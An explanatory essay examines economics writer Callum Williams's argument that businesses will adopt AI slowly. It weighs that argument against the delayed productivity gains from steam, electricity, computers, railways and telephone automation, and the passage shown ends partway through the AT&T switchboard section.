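# Callum Williams on AI and the slow spread of earlier technologies

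## What Callum Williams argues about AI and earlier technologies

Callum Williams is senior economics writer at The Economist. He joined in 2014, according to his publisher, Hachette Book Group, and wrote *The Classical School* (2020), a history of economic thought. Since 2023 he has argued that artificial intelligence will change the economy more slowly than its enthusiasts expect. He bases part of his argument on history. Earlier machines such as the tractor took decades to spread, and Williams suspects that today's large firms are slower to change than the firms of that era.

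The Economist's *Your job is (probably) safe from artificial intelligence*, published in May 2023, collected several of the enthusiasts' high early expectations for AI. Goldman Sachs thought that widespread adoption could add 7% to annual global GDP over ten years. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, saw a more than 10% chance of "explosive growth" this century, by which he meant global output rising by over 30% a year.

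A general-purpose technology, such as steam power or electricity, is one that most industries end up using and that prompts further inventions. Baily and Kane (2026) add the condition that the technology itself keeps improving, and they find suggestive evidence that generative AI qualifies. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users to the rest of the economy. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. In an example that the economist Diane Coyle gave to Vanek Smith (2026), a builder with a digger is more productive than a builder with a shovel. A country's labour productivity depends on diffusion as much as on invention. For example, if a new tool raises output per hour by 20% at the firms that use it, and those firms account for a twentieth of all output, national output per hour rises by only 1%.

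### Which texts are his

The Economist prints its articles unsigned, so it is harder to tell what one of its writers thinks. But two texts from 2023 to 2025 can be attributed to Williams with some confidence.

One is The Economist's *Your employer is (probably) unprepared for artificial intelligence*, published in July 2023. That month Arjun Ramani, then the paper's global business and economics correspondent, told newsletter readers that "my colleague, Callum Williams, and I" had just written about the difference between consumers picking up an app and businesses reorganising around a technology. The blog The Reductionist reprinted the passage as *AI Vey*. Ramani did not give the article's title there, but the subject, the week and the phrase "full-scale reorganisation" match.

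The other is a long interview of 27 March 2025 on Manifold, the podcast of Steve Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University who also runs a company selling AI for customer service. Williams speaks in his own name in the interview. He describes his writing on AI as being on the "more bearish" side and, correcting himself mid-sentence, calls it what "we've written", so he probably contributed to more than one of The Economist's articles, but it is unclear which. Nobody seems to have publicly credited him with the May 2023 article on jobs or with *What happened to the artificial-intelligence revolution?*, from July 2024, though both fit his views closely.

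Williams returned to the subject on 14 May 2026, when he discussed AI and the history of the labour market on The Economist's daily podcast, in an episode titled *Fired alarm* (2026). The same day, the paper published an unsigned article on the same theme, *The jobs apocalypse* (2026). He could plausibly have written it, but the only evidence is the timing, and he has colleagues who cover the same ground. Alex Domash, an economics correspondent, presented *Bot the difference*, the podcast item on AI's absence from the economic data. Views at the paper also differ. Its cover the following week carried the headline *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* (2026).

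### The argument, step by step

Williams has never set the argument out formally. Put together from the July 2023 article and the interview, it runs roughly like this:

1. A new technology raises output only when ordinary businesses adopt it and reorganise around it.
2. In past cases this took decades.
3. The causes of the delay still operate, and some of them are stronger now.
4. So AI will raise output slowly.

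The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Ramani and Williams wrote in The Economist that AI's economic impact would be "muted" unless millions of firms beyond places like Silicon Valley adopted it. They said this would require firms to rebuild their operations and in-house data, which is far more than occasionally using a chatbot. In the interview, Williams said that consumers adopt technology faster than ever, citing how quickly ChatGPT and Threads gained users, but that "businesses are the ones who drive productivity growth", and they have been slow to adopt it for years.

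The premise may have at least one exception. Baily and Kane distinguish general-purpose technologies from "inventions in the method of invention", which make research itself more efficient, and they think generative AI may be both. If so, a few laboratories could use it to produce valuable discoveries while the typical insurer or restaurant chain had barely changed how it works. Hsu raised an extreme version with Williams, in which a superintelligent system finds a cure for cancer and the cure generates the returns. Williams instead explained why technology companies dare not stop investing, which is a different question. A defender of the premise could still reply that discoveries also have to spread, because somebody must test, manufacture and prescribe a new drug. This reply supports a weaker version of the premise, in which only a few businesses might matter.

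The July 2023 article relies on the tractor to support the second premise. The unsigned articles use electricity and the personal computer, and the one from May 2023 adds the automatic telephone exchange, which was invented in 1892 but did not eliminate most operators' jobs until the 1980s. In the interview, Hsu, not Williams, cited the standard example of the electrified factory. Both stressed delay, but neither treated the old timetables as forecasts. Hsu said that he did not expect AI to take as long, only longer than people think, and Williams remarked that a language model requires fewer changes from its buyer than a tractor or a factory system did.

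The third premise is needed because, without it, a critic could accept the historical dates and answer that the obstacles have gone. The July 2023 article, headlined *Machine dreams*, argues that diffusion has become slower and offers three possible reasons: the nature of the newer technologies, sluggish competition and growing regulation. As evidence, it cites a widening gap between firms. In 2017 an American firm at the 75th percentile earned a return on invested capital 20 percentage points above the median firm's, twice the gap of 2000. This evidence is indirect, because a firm can earn high returns by facing few competitors as well as by using better technology.

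In the interview, Williams more tentatively suggested some further causes. Companies are larger and more bureaucratic than they were when tractors were spreading. He also thinks people in the West have come to care more about avoiding big losses than about making big gains, though he called that "quite speculative". When Hsu observed that founders building a company from nothing adopt AI readily, Williams replied that there are too few such founders. The rate of new business creation rose during the pandemic but remains well below its level in the 1960s and 1970s. New firms matter to the argument because they have nothing to reorganise, so if enough of them appear and grow, the economy can change even if the old firms don't.

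Williams complained to Hsu that believers in rapid adoption kept moving their deadline, from 2024 to the autumn of 2024 to early 2025. The complaint is fair, but his own conclusion, that AI will spread "slowly", has no deadline. The only time limit in the May 2023 article is that AI will sweep the labour market in less than 90 years, which few people would dispute.

The May 2026 article on jobs is more helpful because its argument can be tested against evidence and could turn out to be wrong. It says that diffusion "always proceeds slowly", citing the economist Robert Gordon's finding that since 1300, GDP per person in the most advanced economy of the day has never grown by more than about 2.5% a year. The Economist then lists what would count against the historical pattern: American growth above that ceiling, together with weak wages, a jump in profits and heavy job losses in many industries.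 The inference from Gordon's finding is debatable, since growth might have stayed under 2.5% for reasons other than slow diffusion (each new technology might have been a small part of a large economy). The article also concedes that something unprecedented may still happen.

### Slow, late or small

"AI will disappoint" can mean that firms adopt it slowly, that the gain in output arrives late, or that the total gain is small. These claims are separate. Firms could adopt a technology quickly but wait years for the benefit, and a technology that took half a century to spread could still transform the economy once it had spread.

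Williams plainly makes the claim about adoption, which is the subject of the July 2023 article. In March 2025 he told Hsu that "even I have been surprised by how slow it's been". He also makes the claim about timing. In the interview he asked himself whether AI had yet affected jobs or productivity growth, answered that it had not, and found it odd that some prominent economists would not discuss this. He seems to allow in the same answer that events will eventually prove him wrong, which makes sense only if he expects a gain at some point.

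He does not claim in either text that the total gain will be small. The July 2023 article uses the word "muted" only with a condition, introduced by "unless". He came closest to such a claim when he suggested to Hsu that easily produced text can lower productivity, as when staff send each other machine-written documents that nobody has thought about, and that a person who hands over the writing may stop doing the thinking. These effects would reduce the total gain, but he does not say how large that gain would be.

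The claim that the gain will be small comes from an unsigned article in The Economist of May 2023, which used the work of the economic historian Robert Fogel as a "useful blueprint". Fogel estimated that without railways America would have reached its income of 1 January 1890 by 31 March of that year, about three months late, because canals and other transport would have done nearly as well. The Economist expected AI to have a "modest impact on productivity", partly because language models can do little of the manual work, such as building and farming, that makes up about a fifth of rich-world GDP. Fogel's result depends on how good the alternatives to railways were, not on how quickly railways spread. Evidence that firms are slow to adopt AI therefore does not support the prediction that its effect will be small. The July 2024 article, which focuses on slow adoption, leaves open that businesses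 "may wake up to the true potential of AI".

### Stagnation, and the quarrel with Tyler Cowen

Near the end of the interview, Hsu asked about Tyler Cowen, a George Mason University economist who, like the investor Peter Thiel, had long complained that technological progress had slowed. Hsu said Cowen had now "thrown in the towel" and expected AI to make progress very fast. Williams replied that Cowen was "way too bullish" on AI.

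Williams follows Thiel in separating bits from atoms, that is, computing from the physical economy, and he thinks progress in the physical economy has obviously slowed. Average travel speeds in Britain rose through the 19th and 20th centuries, levelled off and are now falling. The Empire State Building went up in about a year, which he cannot imagine happening today. Williams said that AI is "completely amazing" and that he uses it all the time, but he called the notion that AI by itself undoes all of that stagnation "completely wrong".

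Hsu objected that physics explains some of the slowdown, since flying much faster than sound burns fuel and causes sonic booms. He added that engineers had mastered atoms at the scale of the microchip, where performance has improved by factors of a million. Williams granted the point about chips, but he held that the rules under which a technology operates matter as much as the technology, and that regulation keeps aircraft flying well below any physical limit. If he is right, permission is scarce, and a smarter machine does not help much in getting it. Still, the claim he rejects, that AI will reverse decades of stagnation, is an extreme one. AI could fall well short of that and yet raise output a good deal.

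Cowen's own position is also very different from the one Hsu described. Seven weeks before the interview came out, Cowen (2025) guessed in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* that AI would add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. He cited the history of diffusion, which he thinks should bring enthusiasts "back down to earth", although he expects AI to spread faster than electricity did. He gave more weight to other reasons. Sectors that improve slowly, such as government and education, tend to become a larger share of the economy, and they will use AI badly. When people and machines work together, the weakest participant often limits the result, and that will soon be the human. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number that reached patients would depend on how fast the American drug regulator worked.

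He has kept to this view. *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), a post on his blog, Marginal Revolution, reposts a passage in which he told The Economist that better AI makes the shortcomings of everything it has to work with, from energy supply to sluggish institutions, matter more. According to a summary of his May 2026 speech, reproduced in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), growth would rise from about 2% to about 2.5%. That increase is modest, but compounded over thirty years it would make the economy about 16% larger than it would otherwise have been.

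So the two men disagree less than the interview suggests, and Williams may have been answering Hsu's paraphrase more than Cowen. They still differ on what the obstacle is. Williams thinks it is mostly adoption, because firms do not buy the technology or do not reorganise their work around it. Cowen's bottlenecks would still be a constraint even if every firm had done both. Proof that ordinary businesses had taken up AI and reorganised within a few years would therefore seriously weaken Williams's argument, while Cowen could accept it without changing his forecast.

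## Why steam, electricity and computers raised output late

Two unsigned articles from 2023 give the fullest statement of the second premise, that past technologies took decades to raise productivity. The Economist's *The AI boom*, published that February, describes three cases. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but steam's contribution to British productivity growth peaked after 1850. Inventors had made the key advances in electricity before 1880, yet American productivity growth slowed between 1888 and 1907. In 1987, nearly three decades after the first silicon integrated circuits, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The productivity boom came in the mid-1990s. In its May article on jobs, The Economist repeats the electricity and computer cases and dates the electrical boom to after the first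 world war.

These dates are broadly right. A gain can come late because few firms have the technology, the technology is still poor, firms have not reorganised around it, or statisticians cannot detect the result. Only some of these causes may apply to AI, so it matters which ones delayed the gains from steam, electricity and computers.

### The arithmetic of slow adoption

Some of the delay occurs because a technology has little effect on national output while few firms use it. Suppose a technology raises output per hour by 30% at each firm as soon as the firm adopts it. If firms producing 5% of national output have adopted it after ten years, national output per hour is 1.5% higher than it would have been. That adds about 0.15 percentage points to growth each year, which is too little to notice because measured growth varies by more than that for other reasons.

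If adoption then reaches 50% by year 25, output per hour is 15% higher, and the technology has added about 0.8 points a year to growth over the last fifteen years. People living through this would see almost no gain for a decade and then a boom, although the technology worked equally well throughout. If adoption had reached 50% in five years, the technology would have added about 2.8 points a year, which would be obvious. The gain at 50% adoption is the same in both cases, so faster adoption brings the gain sooner but doesn't make it larger.

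The example assumes that each adopter gets the full 30% at once. The first adopters of electricity got much less.

### From one engine to a motor on every machine

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, wrote "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990) to explain Solow's puzzle. He restated and defended the argument in "Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth" (2000). "From Shafts to Wires" (Devine, 1983) covers the engineering history behind the argument in more detail.

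In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines. It turned metal shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and if a shaft or the engine broke, work stopped in a whole room or the whole building. Owners built such factories on several floors around the engine, according to a History News Network summary of David's paper.

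Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. Early adopters typically replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s some factories began to use "group drive", giving each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Group drive let one department stop its machines while the others kept working, and it typically cut a factory's coal use by 20 to 25%. But as Devine points out, fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so the coal saving was worth less than 1% of those costs.

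The larger gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine has its own motor. Owners no longer needed overhead shafts, so they could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes anywhere in the building and put up lighter roofs. In *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?* (2025), a conversation with fellow economist Erik Brynjolfsson, Paul Krugman says the sprawling modern factory replaced the cramped six-storey mill as a result. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported in 1901 that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Crocker had also co-founded a company that made motors, so his figures may be too high. But the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, who was a customer, said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

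American manufacturers adopted electric motors slowly at first. According to David, the motors provided well under half of 1% of manufacturing's mechanical horsepower at the end of the 1880s, about 5% in 1899, about 11% in 1904 and more than half only in the 1920s. By 1929 the share was 78%, on Devine's figures. David found that the switch to unit drive was strongly associated with a surge between 1919 and 1929 in manufacturing's total factor productivity (the part of output that the measured quantities of labour and capital do not explain).

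On the figures that Devine reproduces, output per hour in manufacturing grew by about 1.3% a year in the three decades before 1919 and by about 5.6% a year in the 1920s. Factories produced 64% more in 1929 than in 1919, with 5% fewer hours of work. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, rose by half in that decade. It would probably have kept falling if owners had only bought more machines, so the rise suggests that they were using buildings and equipment better. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) also traces this surge in productivity to a new kind of factory built around the dynamo, which saved fixed capital while raising output per worker.

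Owners delayed switching to unit drive because it needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, since each motor had to meet the peak demand of its own machine. Getting the full benefit also required a new layout and perhaps a new building, and the old shafts still worked. Some engineers defended group drive as late as 1926, and one shoe factory in Maine kept its line shafts until 1962. Economists use the term "complementary investment" for the spending on layouts, skills and procedures that a technology needs before it pays off. In David's account, the need for this investment is the main reason for the delay, which fits Williams's first premise well.

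The supply and price of electricity also help explain the delay. The Economist says that the key technical advances in electricity came before 1880, but David dates the main components of a universal supply system, able to bring power to factories across the country, to about 1902 or 1903. The real price of electric power fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. A manufacturer who put off buying motors until 1915 may have been sensibly waiting for cheaper electricity. Counted from 1902, the delay before the boom was less than twenty years.

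More recent research also questions how long factories took to benefit. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) studied industries within American counties from 1890 to 1940. If electricity raised productivity, the gains should have been largest in industries that had used a lot of energy before electricity arrived and were in counties close to early hydroelectric plants. They found "rapid and long-lasting" gains in labour productivity, soon followed by investment in capital and changes in organisation. Productivity rose without any growth in employment where firms had been large to begin with, while output and employment both grew where firms had been small.

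This finding is compatible with a late national boom, because in the invented example every adopter gains at once and the economy as a whole still shows almost no gain for ten years. But it weakens the idea that factories had electricity for decades before they worked out how to use it. Energy-hungry industries near a dam may have had the most to gain, so the typical factory could have been slower to benefit. If Fiszbein and colleagues are right, though, a good part of the national delay came from the slow spread of cheap power, whereas AI firms can already sell their product to anyone with an internet connection.

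In 1990, David thought the comparison between computers and dynamos suggested that people were giving up on computers too soon. He did not think it guaranteed a boom, and he denied that anyone could use the pace of the dynamo's spread to predict the computer's. The Economist's May 2023 article used the delay in electricity's gains to support its forecast of a modest gain from AI. Electricity is an odd choice for this, because the factories did eventually get their boom. Neither 2023 article names David, and Williams does not mention David's work in the July article or the Manifold interview.

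### Steam was late because it was expensive

The figures for steam come from *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts. Crafts used growth accounting, which divides the growth of output per worker among its sources. One of the two ways steam could contribute was through extra engines per worker. Crafts measured this by multiplying the growth of steam horsepower per worker by the engines' share of national income. In 1850–70, for example, horsepower per worker grew by 5.2% a year and the engines' share of income was 1.2%, so the extra engines added about 0.06 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker.

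The other was through cheaper steam power. Crafts measured this by the social saving, which is the extra cost of using the next best alternative to a technology. Here the alternative was the older, more expensive steam engine. Cheaper steam power added another 0.06 points in the same period. Crafts made similar estimates for the railways, which then ran entirely on steam.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total from steam |
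|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

*Contribution to the growth of British labour productivity, in percentage points a year, from Crafts.*

The totals support The Economist's date. Crafts (2004), the published version of the paper, puts the peak of steam's contribution about a hundred years after Watt's invention. But more than two-thirds of that peak came from railways. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, and railways were making their largest contribution within twenty to forty years. The "nearly a century" therefore runs from Watt's patent to the peak of railways, a different invention that also used steam. The stationary engine, which Watt improved, was slow to raise output, and its contribution was still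 rising after 1870.

Steam power spread slowly mainly because it was expensive. In a Lancashire textile mill, one horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Watt's engine burned two and a half times as much coal per horsepower as the high-pressure engines of the mid-19th century. Those later engines became economic in textile mills only after the invention of a better boiler in the early 1840s. By 1870 the annual cost had fallen to £8. Steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830, and in America it became cheaper in most places only in the 1850s, so a mill owner with a good river was right to keep the water wheel. The Economist also cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that industrialising Britain lacked the capital to build plants and machines until owners had reinvested enough of their profits.

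Steam is therefore good evidence that a famous invention can take a very long time to raise output, but much weaker evidence for Williams's complaint that businesses are slow to adopt technology that is already profitable.

### Computers and the productivity J-curve

Computers appear to have raised productivity in the 1980s, despite Solow's remark. In the estimates that Crafts compares with those for steam, information and communications technology (ICT) contributed 0.68 percentage points of the 1.36% annual growth in American labour productivity between 1974 and 1990, or half. That includes both the use of the equipment and productivity gains in making it. Growth was disappointing because the rest of the economy contributed so little. Adjusting computer prices for quality favours computers over steam in this comparison, perhaps by almost 0.2 points, but even without that adjustment their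 contribution would exceed steam's in its best period. Crafts wrote that "perhaps the true paradox is that so much was expected of ICT".

The boom was still real, with labour productivity growing by 2.43% a year from 1996 to 2001. Information technology contributed 1.79 points of that. The boom came late partly because computers, like the earlier technologies, took time to spread. They provided about 0.6% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, almost 14% in 1990 and, by David's extrapolation, a little under 38% in 1997. By this measure, computerisation at the end of the 1980s had got about as far as factory electrification had at the start of the 20th century.

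Another part of the explanation may be complementary investment that the statistics leave out. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that this omission makes measured productivity too low in a technology's early years and too high later. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each make one unit a day, and it takes ten of them off production to redesign the work around new software. The firm now makes 90 units with the same hours, so its measured productivity falls by 10%, although those ten people are building something of lasting value. When they return and the new system works, the firm makes 115 units. Measured productivity has risen by 28% from its low point, but part of that rise is a return on the earlier work, which the statistics did not count. On a graph, the dip and later rise look like a J.

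Brynjolfsson gave Krugman a real-world version. If the computer maker Dell doubled its output by building a second factory, statisticians would count the building as investment. If it did so by retraining staff and redesigning the work at its first factory, they would not count that effort as an asset.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, once they count intangible investment related to research, software and computer hardware, American total factor productivity was 11.3% higher than the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. This correction to the level of productivity is big, but its increase between those dates adds only about 0.3 points a year to growth. In the conversation with Krugman, Brynjolfsson said that labour productivity growth had fallen from about 3% a year during the boom to about 1.4% after 2005. Uncounted investment can explain only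 a small part of that fall, especially because counting it also raises growth in the earlier years.

The J-curve is also hard to test while it is happening. Weak productivity figures could mean that firms are reorganising or that the technology is not very useful. Telling these apart requires separate evidence that firms are investing in reorganisation. In 2018 Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI's effect on measured productivity through such investment was small but growing.

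The J-curve also supports Williams's argument less than it first appears to. It describes firms that have adopted a technology and are working hard to reorganise around it, but have yet to see the benefit. Williams complains that most firms have hardly started. If the J-curve explained why AI had not shown up in the figures in early 2025, a boom would probably follow, perhaps fairly soon.

### What the railways can and cannot show

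Robert Fogel estimated that by 1890 railways had put American income only about three months ahead of where it would have been without them. His estimate differs from the cases of steam, electricity and computers because it concerns the size of a gain, not its delay. The Economist quotes Fogel as saying that he aimed to show how thin the evidence was that railways had played a decisive role, not to refute the idea.

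Later economists have found larger effects than Fogel did. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (2016), Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck measured how railways changed each county's access to every other market. They estimated that removing the railways in 1890 would have cut the total value of American farmland by 60%, and that extra canals could have made up little of the loss. The annual cost would have been only a few per cent of national income, so the estimate does not overturn Fogel's result for farming.

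Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg's *Railroads, Reallocation, and the Rise of American Manufacturing* (2019) is a more serious challenge. Fogel's method assumes, roughly, that labour and capital were already in their best uses, so that the railways' benefit was the transport cost they saved. Hornbeck and Rotemberg argue that many counties had too little manufacturing because frictions kept their factories from growing. When a railway arrived and those factories expanded, the economy gained more than the saving on freight. Allowing for this, they found much larger gains than earlier studies. If something similar holds for AI, a calculation based only on the labour it saves would miss part of the benefit.

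### How much can three or four cases prove?

Economists study steam, electricity and computers because these technologies turned out to matter. The list leaves out promising inventions that never raised output, and including them would make the record look worse. It also leaves out improvements that raised output quickly. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) gives the example of a better bread oven, which helps only bakers and so does not count as a general-purpose technology. We therefore cannot use the list to work out how often a promising technology raises output late, rather than soon or never.

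Crafts put the delay at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. For computers it was about 25, counted from the microprocessor of the early 1970s. One could conclude from these three cases that the gains take decades, or that the delay roughly halves each time. Kishtainy leans towards the second reading and expects AI to affect productivity sooner than earlier technologies did, though without the spectacular growth some enthusiasts predict.

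In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) thinks two other episodes deserve as much weight as electrification. One is the great productivity boom after the second world war, which was not driven by any radical new technology. The other is the computer boom, which lasted about ten years and had faded by about 2005.

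## Why businesses take up new technology slowly

A firm can start using a language model without buying an engine or moving its machines, so the costs that held back steam and electric motors may matter less for AI. Williams therefore needs another reason to expect slow adoption, and in the July 2023 article for The Economist, he and Ramani look for one within businesses themselves.

Only 4% of American farms had a tractor in 1920, and fewer than half did even in the 1950s. Japan produces more patents per person than any country except South Korea, and its researchers invented the QR code and the lithium-ion battery, but its firms are slow to use new technology. In the late 2010s only 47% of large Japanese firms managed their supply chains with computers, compared with 95% in New Zealand. The Economist estimates that Japan is about 40% poorer than its record of innovation would predict, though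 slow adoption may not explain all of that, since Japan also has an unusually old population. France has an average record of invention, but ideas spread well there, and the productivity gap between a top French firm and a middling one is less than half the gap in Britain.

Ramani and Williams contrast businesses with consumers, who take up new technology faster. By one estimate TikTok gained its first 100m users in a year, but only 1.6% of American firms used machine learning in 2020, and a fifth of firms in rich countries still have no website.

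### Technology had been spreading faster

Ramani and Williams also report that technologies spread faster and faster during the 19th and 20th centuries. Electricity spread faster than tractors, office computers passed 50% adoption in a couple of decades, and the internet spread faster still. If that trend had continued, AI would spread faster than any of them. The tractor's slow spread therefore gives their argument little support, because the argument depends on a claim that firms have become slower to adopt technology since the mid-2000s.

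They quote Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017) for the earlier acceleration. The two economists studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and traced how much each country used each technology over time, allowing for the country's income. The curves have much the same shape everywhere, rising steeply at first and then more slowly. If one country's curve lies twenty years to the right of another's, the technology arrived there twenty years later. The time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country is called the adoption lag. If a country's curve still runs lower after the early climb, the country uses less of the technology, which Comin and Mestieri describe as a lower intensity of use.

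| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) | Average intensity of use (West = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Tractor | 1892 | 57 | 30 |
| Personal computer | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

*Averages across countries, from Comin and Mestieri. The last column converts their logarithms into percentages.*

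The words The Economist quotes are about the difference between countries in how long new technologies took to reach them. That gap could have narrowed even if technologies had reached rich countries no sooner than before, but the lags fell too. On Comin and Mestieri's trend lines, a technology from 1820 typically took about 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 years to reach any other. A technology from 1980 took about 11 years to reach a Western country and 14 to reach any other.

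This is good evidence that inventions now cross borders sooner, but weaker evidence about businesses, because a country's lag ends when the technology arrives, even if most of its firms ignore it for decades. In the interview *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss, lower incomes* (Rodriguez, Moore and colleagues, 2023), the economist Michael Webb said that electricity and information technology each took about 30 years to reach 50% adoption after they arrived, counting from 1894 for electricity and 1971 for information technology. The starting date matters a great deal here, since The Economist's "couple of decades" refers only to personal computers in offices.

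Comin and Mestieri's results on intensity of use fit Williams's argument better. Newer technologies reached poorer countries sooner, but those countries fell further behind the West in how much they used them. For each year later that a technology appeared, its use outside the West was about 0.5% lower relative to the West. Comin and Mestieri calculate that changes in adoption lags and intensity of use together account for about three-quarters of the widening of the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. If firms take up technology as countries do, most could have AI within a few years and still get little from it.

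### Have firms slowed down since the mid-2000s?

The newest technology in Comin and Mestieri's data dates from 1983, so the data cannot show whether firms slowed down twenty years later. Most of Ramani and Williams's figures cannot show this either, because each describes a single moment. Electric motors supplied only about 5% of the power in American factories in 1899, and a boom followed. The 1.6% figure for machine learning in 2020 could also come from the early years of an ordinary spread. The cloud is better evidence of a slowdown, because the share of business workflows on it had stayed at 25% for five years.

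The gap between firms has widened in productivity as well as in returns on investment. Between 2010 and 2019 output per worker at Britain's most productive firms rose from £98,000 to £108,500, after adjusting for inflation, but did not rise at the least productive firms. In Canada productivity at the leading firms grew about 40% faster than at the rest in the 1990s, and three times as fast from 2000 to 2015. Market power could again be part of the reason, since a firm that can raise its prices appears to produce more per worker.

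The first of Ramani and Williams's three explanations for the slowdown draws on Robert Gordon's view that recent inventions matter less than electricity and others of its era did. A firm has little reason to hurry to adopt a small improvement. This could explain the slow spread of the cloud, which they think is necessary only for the most intensive computing, but it explains AI's poorly, since they call AI "undoubtedly revolutionary". They add that machine learning requires skilled workers and good managers, though that was probably truer of the systems firms built for themselves in 2020 than of a chatbot.

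Weaker competition is a more plausible cause. In the early 21st century people in rich countries founded fewer firms and changed jobs less often, and workers who change jobs take their knowledge of new methods with them. But Williams concedes that by 2023 people were founding firms at the fastest pace in a decade.

On regulation, Ramani and Williams note that heavily regulated industries such as construction, education and health care make up a quarter of American GDP. They also cite the Soviet Union, which launched Sputnik but hardly spread its inventions at all, though central planning is much more stifling than regulation. Webb's example is more relevant. He told Rodriguez and colleagues in 2023 that a language model was already good enough to prescribe medicine, and asked whether the law would allow it within ten years. Doctors' and lawyers' professional bodies decide who may practise,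 and Webb expects them to insist that a human stay in charge. If he is right, the delay will be longest in some of the highly paid jobs where AI could do the most.

### Simple technology, complicated firms

In the 2025 interview on Manifold, Williams suggested that the speed of adoption depends on how complex the technology and the firm are. This links his remarks that a language model requires little of its buyer and that companies have grown more bureaucratic. A simple technology might still spread slowly if many people in a complex firm have a say in the decision.

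Williams was thinking aloud, and one figure he gave Hsu counts against the idea. It showed that large companies were more likely than small ones to use AI, which makes sense because a large firm can spread the cost of setting up a system over more work. Size may still slow the later job of reorganising, so large firms could be among the first to buy AI without benefiting from it until much later.

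Hsu described how a manager's own interests can keep a big firm from buying new technology. His company's software answers customers' calls at less than a tenth of the hourly cost of a person, he said, and connecting it mostly means sending the sound to a different computer. Yet few call centres buy it. The manager who must approve the purchase might lose 80% of his staff, and perhaps eventually his own job. One such manager, at a food-delivery company, told Hsu that his counterparts at older firms would take the meeting and then stall until they retired. Williams recognised this as a principal-agent problem, in which the person who makes a decision has different interests from the people he makes it for.

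The story is believable, but Hsu is a salesman explaining why customers say no, and some of them may be right. He granted that managers cannot easily judge the odds of a hack shutting down their whole customer service at once, whereas human staff rarely all fail on the same day. A commentary from AEI, an American think-tank, blames such caution on the more than 140,000 in-house lawyers at American companies, and reports that nearly half of executives in recent surveys named compliance as their main barrier to adopting AI.

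Williams sees a growing fear of losses in the West, which could speed up adoption as well as slow it down. In the same conversation, he said this fear explains why technology companies spend so heavily on data centres, because a company that held back would look foolish if a rival succeeded. A boss who is afraid of being left behind may likewise buy AI before it is ready.

Citing data from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, Williams also said that half of American businesses did not have a website until about the mid-2000s. He gave the date loosely and from memory. Even if it is right, half of businesses had a site within about 15 years of the web opening to the public in the early 1990s. That is faster than office computers spread on The Economist's figures, and many small businesses had little need for a site. Williams gave a stronger example when he described European firms that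 display goods online but make customers phone or email to buy them. Those firms have adopted the web without reorganising how they sell.

### Ninety years to replace the switchboard

AT&T, the parent of the Bell telephone companies, seems to be an even better example for Williams. It was rich, well run and made its own equipment, yet it took most of a century to automate one task. The Economist's account runs from 1892 to the 1980s and dates the first fully automated Bell office to 1921. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) gives slightly different dates. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the machine in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and replaced its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978.

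These dates make AT&T look slower than it was. When it tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s, the machines were no better than operators and saved little money. The machines matched operators for speed and accuracy only in the late 1910s. AT&T then moved fairly fast, and dial service covered 32% of its system by 1930 and 60% by 1940. Operators' jobs lasted longer partly because a city that switched to dial still needed about half of its operators for long-distance calls and enquiries.

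The early delay was partly because so much else depended on the operator, who also timed calls and wrote the billing tickets. To replace operators, AT&T had to change its handsets, directories, buildings and accounts. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, and they could not dial a name until AT&T put letters beside the numbers.

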